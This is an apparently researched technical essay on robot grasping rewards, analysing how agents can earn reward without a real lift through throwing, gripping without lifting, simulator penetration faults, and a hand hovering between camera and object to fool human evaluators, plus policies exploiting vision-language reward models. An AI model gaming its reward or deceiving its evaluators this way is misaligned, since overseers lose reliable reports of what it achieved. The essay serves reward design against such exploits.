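An object tossed straight up stays below a speed limit s for 2s/g seconds around the top of its flight, whatever its launch speed, because gravity (g) changes its velocity by 9.81 m/s every second. With a limit of 0.2 m/s, the object is slow enough for 0.041 s. A simulation that checks speed 20 times a second has 0.05 s between checks, so about 82% of vertical tosses are checked while the object is below the limit. At 50 checks a second, every vertical toss is checked at least twice during that time.

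Some code estimates speed from the difference between consecutive positions, as *Catch It! Learning to Catch in Flight with Mobile Dexterous Hands* (2024) does. This estimate still passes through zero near the top of a throw, because under constant acceleration it equals the true velocity halfway between the two measurements.

Requiring the object to be still at two consecutive steps closes this gap at 20 Hz. A freely flying object's vertical velocity changes by 0.49 m/s between checks, so it cannot be within 0.2 m/s of zero at both. At 50 Hz, four consecutive checks are enough. In general, the time from the first check to the last must exceed 2s/g, where s is the speed limit (0.2 m/s here) and g is gravitational acceleration.

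Mc Gartoll and colleagues require much more than this minimum. The object must be within 2 cm of its goal, move at less than 0.12 m/s and rotate at less than 1.5 radians per second. It must meet these conditions and keep the required arm contacts for 10 steps after a movement, or for 25 steps when the task is to hold it in place. Between the first and tenth steps, gravity would change a free object's velocity by about 1.8 m/s, so no tossed object could stay under the speed limit.

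### How long must the object stay up?

A hold time can also apply to height alone. An object launched at speed v stays above a threshold h for

2√(v² − 2gh)/g seconds.

Ten steps at 20 Hz take 0.5 s. To stay above 4 cm for that long, an object must be launched at about 2.6 m/s, which takes it to a peak of 35 cm. The first and tenth checks are 0.45 s apart, so a well-timed launch at about 2.4 m/s can also pass. The next table uses the full 0.5 s.

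| Hold time above 4 cm | Steps at 20 Hz | Launch speed needed | Peak height |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 s | 1 | 0.9 m/s | 4.3 cm |
| 0.25 s | 5 | 1.5 m/s | 12 cm |
| 0.5 s | 10 | 2.6 m/s | 35 cm |
| 1 s | 20 | 5.0 m/s | 1.3 m |
| 2 s | 40 | 9.9 m/s | 4.9 m |

Raising the height threshold has less effect than requiring a longer hold. A tossed object must launch at 2.6 m/s to stay above 4 cm for half a second, and at only 2.8 m/s to stay above 10 cm for the same time. Requiring a one-second hold rules out most accidental tosses, but a powerful simulated arm might still throw the object fast enough.

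An upper limit on height works better. A tossed object stays in a band of height b longest if it peaks at the top of the band, where it spends 2√(2b/g) seconds within the band. For a 6 cm band, such as the range from 17 to 23 cm in *Benchmarking Action Spaces*, this is 0.22 s. No single toss can meet a half-second hold requirement unless the band is at least 31 cm high. A designer who already has a goal position with a tolerance of a few centimetres can exclude tosses by adding a short hold time, without measuring speed or contact.

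*HANDFUL* has a weaker requirement. Its episodes run for their full length, and the main evaluation counts only those that meet the success condition at the final step. A tossed block would have to be at the goal at that step, with the grasping fingers still close to it. This excludes blocks that only pass through the goal earlier in the episode, but it doesn't test whether a block at the goal would have stayed there.

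Long hold times make learning harder, since an agent that holds the object for nine steps gets the same result as one that drops it immediately. Mc Gartoll and colleagues therefore give a small reward of 0.15 for each step the object stays settled at the goal, then a bonus of 20 for completion. *Catch It!* instead gives a stability reward based on how long the hand has held the object. If that reward equals the running duration and is given at every step, an unbroken hold of 20 steps earns 210 units, while two separate holds of ten steps earn 110 in total.

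Passing an object between arms may require a short release, so Mc Gartoll and colleagues end the episode only after the required arm contacts have been missing for more than 0.48 s. In that time, an object tossed straight up at 2.35 m/s could rise 28 cm and return to its starting height. Their two speed penalties would subtract about 55 points for such a toss, far more than the completion bonus, but less than 2 points for letting the object fall from rest for 0.1 s.

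A still object may be resting on the back of the hand or wedged against a wall, and stillness does not measure how much extra load a grasp could bear. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* (2026), which trains a hand to turn objects it is holding, notes that an object can reach its target pose while only loosely supported or held by too few contacts. Its reward therefore also includes an estimate of grasp quality, calculated from friction cones and compared with the stable grasp at the start of the episode.

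### Letting a program do the lifting

A designer can prevent throwing by not letting the policy control the lift. The policy positions the fingers, and then a fixed program raises the hand slowly and checks whether the object rises with it. Koenig and colleagues used this kind of lift in their experiment with a three-fingered hand.

In *Sequential Dexterity* (2023), the code forces the hand to rise during the second half of grasp training. The grasping reward has no term for height and depends on the total distance between the fingertips and the object. If an unstable grip lets the object fall, that distance grows and the reward drops.

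The reward is meant to equal 1 while the fingertips' distances to the object total less than 10 cm, and to decay exponentially beyond that. (With the published constants, the printed formula has the wrong sign and would make the reward increase with distance.) If the object falls away until the distances total 1 m, the reward drops to about 0.01. Once the hand moves upwards, the reward for closeness therefore depends on grip, and the agent gains nothing by throwing the object.

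*Manipulation with two-stage training*, an example in the documentation for the physics simulator Genesis World, separates learning from lifting more completely. The policy moves an open gripper into position around a box. Once the policy finishes, a script closes the fingers and lifts, and the result doesn't affect the reward. The only reward is exp(−D), where D is the total distance between matching reference points on the gripper and the box.

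The box is fixed in place during training, and the evaluation code frees it so that the arm can lift it. The policy therefore cannot earn reward by hitting the box, but it also has no reason to avoid touching it. A training reward close to 1 shows only that the gripper is well aligned. The scripted lift during evaluation can show that the fingers slip, but the policy cannot learn from that failure unless the training code is changed.

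Removing the table tests the same thing as lifting the hand. Christen and colleagues lower the surface under the object and count a grasp as successful if the object doesn't slip and fall within five seconds. An object would have to be thrown upwards at about 25 m/s to take that long to return to its starting height.

Their results show why a physical test is useful, since many hand poses that looked like grasps failed to support the object. They placed the simulated hand directly into grasp poses recorded from people and had a controller try to hold each pose. Only 35% of the test grasps held. After an adjustment that brought the fingers closer to the object's surface, 50% held, and the trained policy reached 63% on the same test set. Some failures may reflect differences between a human hand and the simulated one.

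A scripted lift also takes time to simulate, and it gives credit late if the reward depends only on the final outcome. It suits tasks where grasping is the hard part and the lift can follow a standard path. It works less well when the robot has to swing the object around an obstacle or adjust its grip while moving. An object will also rise with the hand if the fingers have slid underneath it, so a task that requires a pinch still needs a contact test.

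### Pushing and shaking the held object

A stronger test applies forces that would dislodge an object that is only resting on the hand. If a 50 g cube lies on top of the hand, an upward force of just over 0.49 N lifts it off. With a friction coefficient of 0.3, a sideways force of about 0.15 N makes it slide. Two fingers that squeeze the cube from opposite sides with 2 N each can resist both forces.

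*Leveraging Contact Forces for Learning to Grasp* (Merzić, Bogdanovic and colleagues, 2018) includes this kind of test in its reward. A simulated three-fingered hand with a fixed base had ten seconds to grasp an object, with gravity switched off. The simulator then pushed the object with a force of 12 N, upwards for half a second and then downwards for another half second. The grasp passed if the object stayed within a 5 cm diameter of its earlier position. The test result was the largest part of the reward, which also included a term for the object's squared speed.

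An object that nothing is holding fails by a wide margin, since a free 500 g object would move 3 m during the first push alone. But a fixed force of 12 N is a harder test for light objects than for heavy ones, because it is about 24 times the weight of a 50 g cube and only three times the weight of a 400 g object.

Their success rates show that a policy can learn to pass the test, though not reliably with every object. When they trained a separate policy for each starting pose, policies that received contact forces passed with 91% of poses for a toy donut, 62% for a bottle and 37% for a roll of tape. Without contact forces in the observations, the figures were 81%, 58% and 35%. Both versions used the same reward, so the comparison shows how much touch information helped the policy, but not how much the force test improved learning.

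Mc Gartoll and colleagues use added forces at two stages. Before training, they screen candidate grasps by multiplying the object's weight by four, so the load scales with its mass. They also apply a 10 N force and a 0.5 N·m torque along six axis directions, for 0.1 s each. Grasps that survive must then hold under normal gravity, with the object drifting less than 10 cm and rotating less than 45 degrees. The robot starts its training episodes from the grasps that pass.

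During training, the simulator pushes the object in random directions for 0.05 to 0.2 s at a time, with pauses of 0.75 to 2 s between pushes. The random timing prevents the robot from tightening its grip only when it expects a push. The maximum force is zero for the first 2,000 iterations, so the robot can learn without disturbances, and then rises to 20 N over the next 8,000.

Shaking the hand produces similar loads without applying an artificial force to the object. If the hand moves sideways by 2 cm in each direction, three times a second, its peak acceleration is about 7 m/s². A cube resting on the hand slides at μ = 0.3, where friction can accelerate it at up to 2.9 m/s², but not at μ = 1, where the limit is 9.8 m/s². A simulation with friction that high therefore needs a faster shake, about 3.5 cycles per second or more over the same distance. Moving the hand down quickly also shows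 whether an object is only resting on it, because the hand leaves such an object behind if it accelerates downwards faster than gravity.

A real robot can perform a shake test, but a test that is too strong will reject grasps adequate for the task and can teach the policy to squeeze hard enough to damage fragile objects. The designer can set the load from the accelerations expected in use, plus a margin for error, and penalise forces beyond that level.

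Most of the evidence that disturbances during training produce firm grasps comes from complete systems. *RobustDexGrasp* (2025) trained a hand under varying disturbances and reports success with 94.6% of 512 real objects, and stable grasps under significant external forces. It also used a new representation of object shape and staged training, so the disturbances may account for only part of that result.

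## How is a grasp confirmed when contact forces cannot be read?

On a real robot, the program that computes the reward usually has no reading of the force between each finger and the object, so it has to infer a grasp from how far the fingers closed, how hard the gripper's motor worked, or what a camera recorded. People who score attempts from video also lack force readings, even when the video comes from a simulator.

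### Fingers that stop before they meet

The simplest test is to close the gripper and then read the position of its fingers. If the gripper is holding a 4 cm cube, the fingers stop about 4 cm apart, and if it is empty, they close completely. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) used this test on up to 14 real arms, which made more than 800,000 grasp attempts over two months. The test detected large objects well but could miss small or thin ones.

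The check can miss thin objects because the threshold needs a margin for error. If play in the mechanism shifts the position reading by up to 1 mm, the threshold must be at least 1 mm, and a gripper holding a bank card about 0.8 mm thick counts as empty. Thin cloth gives the same false negative when the fingers squash it flat. Worn fingertips can also shift the reading, and Levine and colleagues report that uneven wear changed the shape of the fingers from robot to robot.

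False positives occur when the fingers close on something other than the target, such as the rim of a bin or a neighbouring object. If the designer knows the target's width, the code can accept only gripper openings close to that width.

Throwing and pushing normally fail this test, because the fingers meet when nothing is between them. But an object gripped on the table passes, so a lift reward must also check the height of the hand, which the robot can calculate from its joint angles.

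### An object lost after the grip has locked

Some grippers combine finger position with motor current, as Robotiq's *How to Verify Gripper Contact* (2012) explains for the company's adaptive grippers. When the fingers meet an object, their force rises until the motor current exceeds a limit set by the user, and the motor stops. The motor also stops when one finger presses on the other, so the gripper reads the motor's position to tell the two cases apart.

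A locking mechanism then maintains the grip without any current. If the object slips out later, the fingers stay where they are and the gripper still reports an object. To detect the loss, the program must send a stop command and then resend the close command. If the object is still there, the fingers hardly move, though a soft object may give a little. If the object is gone, the fingers close further and the gripper reports that it is empty.

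A lift reward that relies on the gripper's report can be given even after the object has been lost. Suppose the arm grips a cube by its edge, the grip locks, and the cube slips out halfway up. The hand reaches the target height, the gripper still reports an object, and the agent gets the reward. Repeating the close command at the top prevents this, but the fingers need time to respond, so the method suits a single reward at the end of an episode better than a dense reward.

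A correct reading doesn't show that the grip can carry the object, and neither does a force threshold in simulation. If the current limit allows 5 N per finger and the friction coefficient is 0.3, the gripper would report a 400 g object as gripped on the table, then drop it during the lift.

### The grasp sensor in *SkillS*

In *SkillS*, the grasp sensor that supplies half of the arm-lifting gate described earlier belongs to a simulated Robotiq gripper. The policy also receives the sensor's reading as an observation.

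The reward for stacking one cube on another instead requires a sensor reading of no grasp, because the robot has to let go of the top cube. A false negative would satisfy this condition while the robot was still holding the cube, so the reward also requires the hand to leave a small region around the top cube, which extends 5.5 cm sideways and 2 cm up and down.

The sparse reward for lifting a cube does not use the sensor and equals 1 whenever the cube is at least 18 cm high. The arm's speed limit of 5 cm/s prevents it from earning this reward by throwing the cube. Even a perfectly elastic collision could launch the cube at only about 10 cm/s, enough to raise it by half a millimetre. The speed limit therefore serves much of the purpose of a grasp check in this setup.

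### Comparing pictures before and after a drop

To catch the objects that the finger test missed, Levine and colleagues added a test based on two pictures:

1. After the grasp attempt, the arm rises out of the camera's view and the camera photographs the bin.
2. The robot tries to drop whatever it is holding into the bin.
3. The camera takes a second picture, and a program subtracts one picture from the other.

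If the gripper was empty, the pictures are usually identical. If it was holding something, the dropped object appears only in the second picture.

The camera takes both pictures after the grasp attempt, so an object that the arm pushed or threw has normally settled before the first one. If the camera took the first picture before the attempt, the test would count a push as a grasp, because pushing also moves objects. A scooped object can still pass the test, because it may fall when the fingers open.

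*QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan et al., 2018) used the same comparison to compute rewards for reinforcement learning. Seven real arms made 580,000 grasp attempts. Each attempt earned 1 if the pictures differed by more than a threshold and 0 otherwise, minus a small penalty for each step.

In one version, the policy decided when to end the episode, and the reward also required the gripper to be above a set height at that moment. Without this condition, the policy could have stopped as soon as it gripped an object at the bottom of the bin. Kalashnikov and colleagues point out that objects fall out of weak grasps during the lift, so this version gives the policy more informative failures to learn from.

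Their best policy succeeded in 96% of attempts with unfamiliar objects. They checked 28 attempts labelled as failures and found that three were successes. At a 96% success rate, 28 failures correspond to about 700 attempts, so correcting the three labels would raise the rate by only about 0.4 percentage points. The check covered only labelled failures, so it doesn't show how often the test labelled an empty gripper as a success.

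Small objects probably cause some missed grasps because they change so few pixels. If a 640 × 512 image shows an area 80 cm wide, an object 1 cm across occupies about 64 of its 328,000 pixels. Lowering the threshold would detect more of these objects, but a shadow or a rolling object could then count as a grasp.

The method is also slow, since it gives one sparse reward per attempt and the robot has to drop the object to get it. To get early successes, Kalashnikov and colleagues began with scripted movements biased towards good grasps. In simulation, such a script succeeded about 30% of the time.

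### The hand between the camera and the object

People can also judge grasps by watching video. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017), evaluators compared pairs of one- to two-second clips and chose the better one, typically taking three to five seconds per choice. A neural network, the reward predictor, learned to score behaviour in line with their choices, and the agent trained to maximise those scores.

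If the predicted rewards in two clips add up to R₁ and R₂, the method estimates the probability that a person prefers the first clip as

e^(R₁) / (e^(R₁) + e^(R₂)).

If one clip's total is 1 higher than another's, the predicted probability that an evaluator prefers it is 73%. Training adjusts the predictor's scores until these probabilities match the evaluators' choices as closely as possible. Nobody has to write a formula for a grasp, but the reward can only be as accurate as what evaluators can see in the clips.

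The paper's experiments covered simulated movement tasks and Atari games. The grasping case comes from OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017), which announced the work with DeepMind. A robot that was supposed to grasp items instead placed its manipulator between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to be grasping. Krakovna and colleagues later described the hand as hovering there and cited the case as an example of inaccurate human feedback.

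If evaluators preferred clips in which the hand overlapped the object on screen, the predictor would give that view a high score. The agent could then earn the score by moving the hand between the camera and the object, which is much easier than closing the fingers around the object. It did not need a concept of deception to learn this.

The mistake is easy to miss with a single camera. Suppose a 4 cm ball is 1 m from the camera, and a hand 10 cm across hovers between them, 20 cm from the ball. The hand hides an area 12.5 cm across at the ball's distance, which is more than enough to cover the ball. The hand also looks 25% larger than it would beside the ball, but an evaluator watching a short clip may not notice.

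OpenAI added thick white lines to the scene to help evaluators judge depth, and reports that this addressed the problem. The announcement gives no figures for how often the robot hovered before or after the change.

More feedback alone might not have helped. Christiano and colleagues found that collecting comparisons only at the start of training could lead to strange behaviour. In Pong, some agents learned to avoid losing points but not to score, and kept the same rally going indefinitely. They therefore recommend collecting feedback throughout training. That works if evaluators can recognise the fault in new clips, but here each new clip from the same camera could have reinforced the mistake. Evaluators in the paper's experiments could also answer "can't tell", which removed the pair from the training data. Giving that answer for a hovering hand would have withheld approval but not penalised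 the behaviour.

#### What would have exposed it

A second camera at right angles to the first would have shown the 20 cm gap directly. A depth camera, which measures the distance to each visible surface, would have placed the hand at 80 cm and any visible part of the ball at about 1 m. But if the hand hid the ball completely, the depth image would show only the hand, and the program would need the ball's last known position or a view from elsewhere.

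A lift test needs no extra sensor, because an ungrasped ball stays behind when the hand rises. In this example, the ball starts to reappear once the hand has risen 3.4 cm and is fully visible after 6.6 cm, so the clip must include enough of the lift to reveal it. On a real robot, the finger-position test would also have worked, because fingers closing in front of the ball would have met.

### Classifiers that look for an object in the gripper

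A trained classifier can replace the human evaluator. Amargant, Hönig and Vincze built one for a robot with a camera in its head (*Sim2Real Transfer for Vision-Based Grasp Verification*, 2025). One neural network finds the gripper in the picture, and a second detects whether the gripper contains an object. They trained the system on 12,000 synthetic images and tested it on 518 real ones.

They also tested two vision-language models, which take images and text as input and produce text. The table shows error rates calculated from the reported accuracies.

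| Error | Trained classifier | GPT-4o | Llama 3.2 11B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reports an object in an empty gripper | 25.3% | 5.0% | 51.3% |
| Misses a rigid object | 13.3% | 4.7% | 31.3% |
| Misses a deformable object | 17.1% | 21.9% | 40.0% |

The first row matters most for a reward function, because those errors reward the agent for holding nothing. GPT-4o did best in that row but missed more deformable objects than the trained classifier. A few items, including a black glove and a T-shirt, accounted for 33 of its 46 errors on deformable objects. Amargant and colleagues suggest that GPT-4o may have looked for a recognisable object instead of checking whether anything was in the gripper.

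Speed also affects how a designer can use these models. The classifier took 28 milliseconds per image on a data-centre graphics processor, fast enough for a reward computed 20 times a second. GPT-4o took 2.27 seconds on average, which would suit labelling an attempt after it ends.

The gripper was fully closed in the empty images, so a finger-position reading could have corrected many of the errors in the first row. The test images also don't include the hovering trick. They test the classifier on ordinary pictures, but an agent in training may produce unusual ones.

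### Vision-language models as rewards

Other systems use a vision-language model to score a whole attempt from video. *RoboReward* (2026) gives examples of errors by Gemini Robotics-ER 1.5, a Google model for robotics. In one video, the robot was still holding a toy monkey above a towel, but the model gave it full marks for placing the toy there. In another, the model gave the robot 2 out of 5, although it had opened a drawer as instructed.

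*VLAW* (2026) shows a small vision-language model 16 frames from each attempt and asks whether it succeeded. Asking for a plain yes or no produced too many false positives, so the program accepts an attempt only if the model assigns "yes" a probability above 0.8, which substantially reduced their number. A stricter threshold can also reject more real successes, and it cannot detect events that fall between frames. In a ten-second episode, 16 evenly spaced frames are more than 0.6 s apart, so a block tossed at 2 m/s, which lands after 0.41 s, could complete its flight between two frames.

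*Same Trajectory, Contradictory Rewards (ROBORMBENCH)* (2026) reports that paraphrasing the instruction can lead these models to give contradictory rewards for the same attempt.

#### Evidence that policies exploit these models

*SOLE-R1* (2026) compares the success a reward model reports with the success the robot achieves. When general-purpose models such as GPT-5 and Gemini supplied the reward, failures came mainly from behaviour that raised the predicted progress without solving the task. With the paper's own model, failures came more often from rewards that were too flat or noisy to learn from.

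All the models missed brief events, misread objects in incomplete views, and gave partial credit when things merely looked close to the goal. Misreading incomplete views explains the hovering hand, and partial credit could reward a hand for stopping beside an object.

*From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026) describes a similar failure in a nut assembly task. The agent trained only on rewards from a vision-language model that had no examples of the task. The predicted reward rose during training, but the agent never completed the task. The model produced many false positives, and the agent learned to exploit them. This is stronger evidence of exploitation than an error rate on fixed images, though it doesn't separate false grasps from other assembly failures.

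#### Why a small error rate can be too high

Even a fairly accurate model can give a poor reward when real successes are rare. In the earlier illustration, a random policy lifted the cube once in 10,000 episodes. If a model wrongly detects a grasp in 5% of failures, it rewards about 500 failed episodes for every real lift. If the robot instead starts with a script that succeeds 30% of the time, 10,000 attempts produce 3,000 successes and about 350 falsely rewarded failures, so nearly nine out of ten rewards go to real grasps.

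This calculation treats errors as random, but a model may repeatedly misclassify a particular pose. Once the agent finds that pose, it can return to it in every episode and collect the false reward more often than a 5% error rate on ordinary images would suggest. Requiring the finger-position test to pass as well makes this harder, because the agent would then need a pose that the model misclassifies while something keeps the fingers apart.

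## Do the added conditions create new loopholes?

Every condition described so far leaves some way to earn reward without a proper lift, and a few create loopholes that a plain height reward did not have. Researchers have observed agents using only some of these loopholes. The others can be inferred from the reward formulas, but no published report appears to show an agent learning them.

### Gripping without lifting

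If a grasp bonus is available at every step, an arm can collect it by gripping the cube without lifting it. Suppose the arm has gripped the cube with 180 steps left, the grip earns 1 per step, and a lift takes 30 steps. An arm that never lifts the cube earns 180. The table shows what an arm earns if it lifts the cube at once.

| What success brings | Return from lifting at once | Lifting beats never lifting if |
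|---|---|---|
| 50 once, and the episode ends | 80 | the payment exceeds 150 |
| 50 once, and the arm keeps its grip and its bonus | 230 | the payment is above zero |
| 50 once, but the arm has to let go | 80 | the payment exceeds 150 |
| 5 per step in place of the bonus | 780 | the rate exceeds 1 per step |

When success ends the episode, the success reward has to make up for 150 steps of lost grasp bonus. A task whose last step is putting the object down has the same problem even if the episode continues, because the bonus stops when the fingers open.

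A bonus above 150 still doesn't make the arm lift promptly. If the episode ends at success and the policy can tell how much time is left, the arm can wait until 30 steps before the time limit and then lift, earning 180 plus the bonus. This is more than it would earn by lifting promptly, however large the bonus is.

With discounting, delaying success by one step earns one more bonus b but multiplies the success reward S by γ, so delay is worthwhile only if S is less than bγ/(1 − γ). At γ = 0.99, this limit is 99 times the bonus, and above it, lifting promptly is the best choice. The large final reward and shrinking rewards that Gudimella and colleagues use both discourage waiting.

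The reward in SAPIEN's tutorial has no grasp bonus, but the arm can still earn nearly 2 per action by holding the cube just below the 2 cm threshold. If more than about 50 actions (ten seconds) remain, this adds up to more than the reward of 100 for finishing. With a discount factor of γ = 0.99, the reward for finishing would have to be about 200 to remove the incentive to wait.

Lifting also risks losing the grasp bonus, because the arm may drop the cube. The next table gives the minimum chance of success that makes a lift worth trying, assuming the lift is quick and the arm can't pick the cube up again. The last row uses the reward a language model wrote in *Learning Reward for Physical Skills using Large Language Model*.

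| Reward per step | Gripping on the table | After the lift | After a drop | Chance of success needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| robosuite, block lifting | 1.25 | 2.25 | 1 | 20% |
| PickCube, goal 20 cm up | 2.24 | 5 | 1 | 31% |
| Language model's reward, 10 cm lift | 5 | 5.2 | 0 | 96% |

With the language model's reward, an arm that drops the object one time in ten earns more by never lifting it. The reward's bonus also requires only contact, so the arm can earn it without gripping the object.

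Nobody seems to have reported an arm that collected the grasp bonus by holding a cube without lifting it. The nearest case is the arm trained by Nouri and colleagues, which hovered at an intermediate height, collecting a reward for absolute height.

Still, a robot could plausibly learn to grip the object and stop there. *Waypoint-Based Reinforcement Learning for Robot Manipulation Tasks* (2024) assumes that a manipulation reward has a local maximum at each stage, such as when the gripper has grasped a drawer handle. These maxima help a method that learns one stage at a time, but an ordinary agent can get stuck at one because every small change in its behaviour lowers the reward.

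#### Rewarding progress instead of possession

The designer can remove the incentive to wait by rewarding events and progress. *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation for Object Rearrangement* (2022) gives a reward of 1 for picking up the right object, 4 for each metre the hand then moves towards its resting position, and 2.5 for arriving with the object. It also subtracts 0.002 at each step, so a robot that holds the object and waits loses reward.

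A one-time bonus creates a loophole if the agent can drop the object and pick it up again. At ten steps per cycle, a bonus of 1 per pick-up would add up to 18 over 180 steps. In *Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation*, the robot can't do this because its gripper can't release.

Another option is to subtract reward when the robot undoes its progress, as *Hierarchical Visual Policy Learning for Long-Horizon Robot Manipulation in Densely Cluttered Scenes* (2023) does. The penalty has to match the reward for redoing the work. That paper gives a reward of 1 for a successful pick-and-place. If the penalty for undoing one of four equal stages were only 0.25, the robot would gain 0.75 each time it undid a stage and repeated it.

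### Passing the finger test on the table

A gripper that presses both pads on the top of the cube earns nothing from a plain height reward, but it earns a grasp bonus if the check requires only contact. This may be the easiest way to earn the bonus, because the gripper only has to come down on the cube with its fingers nearly closed.

Some contact sensors make such a press hard to recognise. In *Interpenetration of objects and incoherent force measurement with physx engine*, a thread on NVIDIA's developer forum, one user explains that the contact sensor adds up the forces on a whole body without reporting where they act. A check that uses only this total cannot distinguish contact on the inner pad from contact on the fingertip or the back of the finger.

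The arm can also use the table for support. If it pinches a cube weakly and tips it onto an edge, it passes the grasp check and receives the gated reward for raising the cube's centre, even though the table carries part of the weight.

*Learning Dexterous Manipulation* (Abuelsamen, 2026), a survey of 113 methods for robot hands, describes one that turns objects in the hand and penalises contact between the object and the table, so that the hand doesn't use the table as a third finger. The released code leaves this penalty off by default.

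The sparse lifting reward in *Learning Reward for Physical Skills* requires the gripper to touch the object while the object is off the floor. This rules out wedging the object against the floor, but an object resting on top of the gripper still meets the condition, as does an object standing on a table once the gripper touches it.

*HANDFUL*'s grasp reward doesn't require contact. It counts how many of the chosen fingers are within a set distance of the block, so a hand that surrounds the block without touching it can earn the full reward. The lift term and the success condition give the agent a reason to do more than surround the block.

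### Throwing after a real grasp

A grasp check stops the height reward when the robot lets go. Until then, a fast upward swing earns as much at each height as a careful lift. In one task from *An Empowerment-based Solution to Robotic Manipulation Tasks with Sparse Rewards* (2020), the reward is 500 times the object's height above 1.2 cm, in metres, while both grippers touch the object. At 11.2 cm, this gives 50 per step. An arm that lets go there loses 50 for each later step it could have held the object at that height, so throwing makes sense only near the end of the episode.

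However, a throw can earn the success reward if the success condition leaves out the grasp check. An object released at 5 cm needs an upward speed of only about 1 m/s to reach a 10 cm threshold. The agent collects the gated reward before the release and the success reward after it. PickCube's success condition also omits the grasp check, but its limit on arm speed makes a throw difficult.

A grace period creates a similar gap. Because contact readings are noisy, a designer might let the grasp check stay true for a few steps after contact ends. If it stays true for five steps at 20 steps per second, an object released upward at 2 m/s averages 15 cm above its release point during that time, and all of that height earns reward.

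These throws follow from the formulas, but no report seems to describe an agent that learned one. Disabling the gripper's release prevents them in tasks where the robot never has to let go. In other tasks, the designer can require a grasp or a hold time for success.

### A contact flag that never resets

Some reward functions set a flag once the robot has grasped the object and keep it set, often because the task ends with letting go. If the robot earns reward for height whenever the flag is set, one time step of contact makes that reward available for the rest of the episode. When any touch counts as a grasp, the flag doesn't even prevent batting, because the hit that launches the object also sets the flag. A check that requires contact with both finger pads makes the robot pinch the object briefly first, but the arm can then throw or scoop it.

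This loophole, too, is deduced from the formula. Designers do guard against brief contacts, though. Abuelsamen cites Bench2Dex, a benchmark that for this reason requires its success condition to hold continuously for a set time. *Learning In-Hand Object Reaching to General 6D Poses* gives a one-time completion bonus only after the hand has kept the object within the target tolerances for 20 consecutive steps. If the task ends with a release, the code can clear the flag whenever the object lands outside the goal.

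### Penalties that teach the hand to do nothing

Two cases in Abuelsamen's survey, both from other manipulation tasks, support the earlier concern that a speed penalty can teach the hand to avoid the object. RotateIt trains a hand to turn objects and penalises some rotation. When the penalty applied from the start, the policy learned only to hold the object still, so the designers set the penalty's weight to zero at first and gradually increased it.

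PhysHOI trains simulated humans to copy recorded movements with objects. Touching an object could knock it off its recorded path, so the imitation reward was highest when the simulated human didn't touch it. PhysHOI therefore added a reward term for matching the recorded contacts.

### Fingers that sink into the object

The best-documented exploit of a grasp reward relied on a fault in the simulator. In *Toward Sim-to-Real Directional Semantic Grasping* (2019), Iqbal, Tremblay and colleagues trained a simulated two-finger gripper to grasp household objects from a chosen direction. The policy positioned the gripper over five steps, and the robot then tried to grasp and lift the object. The policy received a positive reward if the gripper still held the object after the lift, and a penalty if the gripper had moved the object before the grasp.

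The policy learned to press the fingers down on top of the object instead of placing them around it. Eventually the physics engine let the gripper snap into place around the object, and the lift succeeded. Pressing straight down hardly displaces an object, so the penalty probably did little to prevent this. The lift test couldn't detect it either, because the object rose with the hand.

The learner trained on recorded attempts by a partly random policy that moved towards the object, so it didn't have to find the trick through its own trials. It only had to give a high score to attempts in which the snap had happened.

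Iqbal and colleagues added a penalty for force on the fingertips before the grasp attempt. They don't report how often the gripper snapped around objects before or after the change. Their final policies, trained only in simulation, grasped real objects in 33% to 100% of attempts, depending on the object and the direction.

#### Why fingers sink in

Many simulators treat a contact like a very stiff spring, so the two bodies overlap slightly under load. The overlap's depth is the contact force multiplied by the contact's compliance, which is how far it gives per newton. At 0.1 mm per newton, a finger pressing with 5 N sinks in by 0.5 mm, and one pressing with 50 N sinks in by 5 mm. Abuelsamen points out that this depth depends on a stiffness someone chose. An agent with strong simulated fingers and no penalty on force can therefore push them well inside an object.

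Christen and colleagues observed that objects can become entangled in the mesh of a simulated hand and then can't fall. This can raise the measured success rate, so they recommend reading it alongside other measures. An entangled object could pass tests for contact, stillness and hold time, and shaking the hand might not free it.

Such faults can also affect published results. Abuelsamen describes a study of handovers between two simulated hands that reported 94% success for one object. That figure included episodes in which the simulator failed to resolve collisions and the object passed through the giver's hand.

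An overlap can also launch the object, as it did in Frizza's simulation. In *Grasping issues*, another thread on NVIDIA's forum, mihai.anca13 reported that a mug shot out of the gripper or spun in its grasp after the fingers' force limit was raised. The posted settings used physics steps of 2.5 milliseconds and let the simulator separate overlapping bodies at up to 100 m/s. If the simulator removed a 5 mm overlap in one step, the object would leave at 2 m/s and rise 20 cm.

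Reducing the grip force isn't always enough. In *Robotiq 2F-140 Gripper*, also on the forum, a user found that objects passed through the fingers at high force and the gripper couldn't hold them at low force. In both threads, users noticed a fault in the simulation, and no agent had learned to exploit it. But if a height reward had no gate, an agent would earn it for launching the mug.

#### Correcting the simulation

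Some designers adjust the physics or add a penalty for overlap. *PiHand* (2026) sets the friction coefficient to 0.7 to prevent objects from sticking unrealistically to the simulated hand and to encourage force-closure grasps. Abuelsamen reports that NVIDIA's benchmark code for assembly tasks reduces the reward as the overlap approaches a millimetre. Abuelsamen also examined 21 methods for turning objects in the hand and found that none penalises overlap in the policy's reward.

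Simulators can also make grasps too weak. In MotrixSim's benchmark, a gripped cube had 10% more friction than it theoretically needed to stay up. The cube stayed in place in MotrixSim's engine but slipped in both tested versions of MuJoCo, by 11 mm in five seconds in the better one. MotrixSim's developers ran this comparison against a competitor, so it needs independent confirmation. If the result is right, a check based only on grip force and the friction coefficient can pass while the cube is slipping.

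### Conditions that forbid good solutions

A grasp check can also withhold reward from robots that lift well. The four-legged robot described earlier scooped up its cube reliably, but it would have failed any two-finger test. A check that counts only fingertip contact rejects a ball cradled in an upturned palm, even if the hand could carry it safely.

Distance limits can exclude good grasps too. For three lifting tasks, *An Empowerment-based Solution* gives the height reward only when the gripper's centre is within 1 cm of the object's centre. One of the objects is a cylinder 10 cm tall, so a firm grip 2 cm above its middle gets no height reward.

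*Multi-skill Mobile Manipulation* counts an object as having slipped from the gripper when it is more than 9 cm from the hand. If the code measures to the object's centre, a robot that holds a 25 cm stick by one end fails immediately.

Penalties that close a loophole may also discourage useful contact. Picking up a coin often requires pressing a fingertip against the table beside it, and a penalty on fingertip force before the grasp discourages this. *Learning Pregrasp Manipulation of Objects from Ungraspable Poses* shows that tipping an object can prepare it for a grasp. The researchers kept the reward simple to avoid over-constraining the motions that emerge, and regularly checked its individual terms for exploitation.

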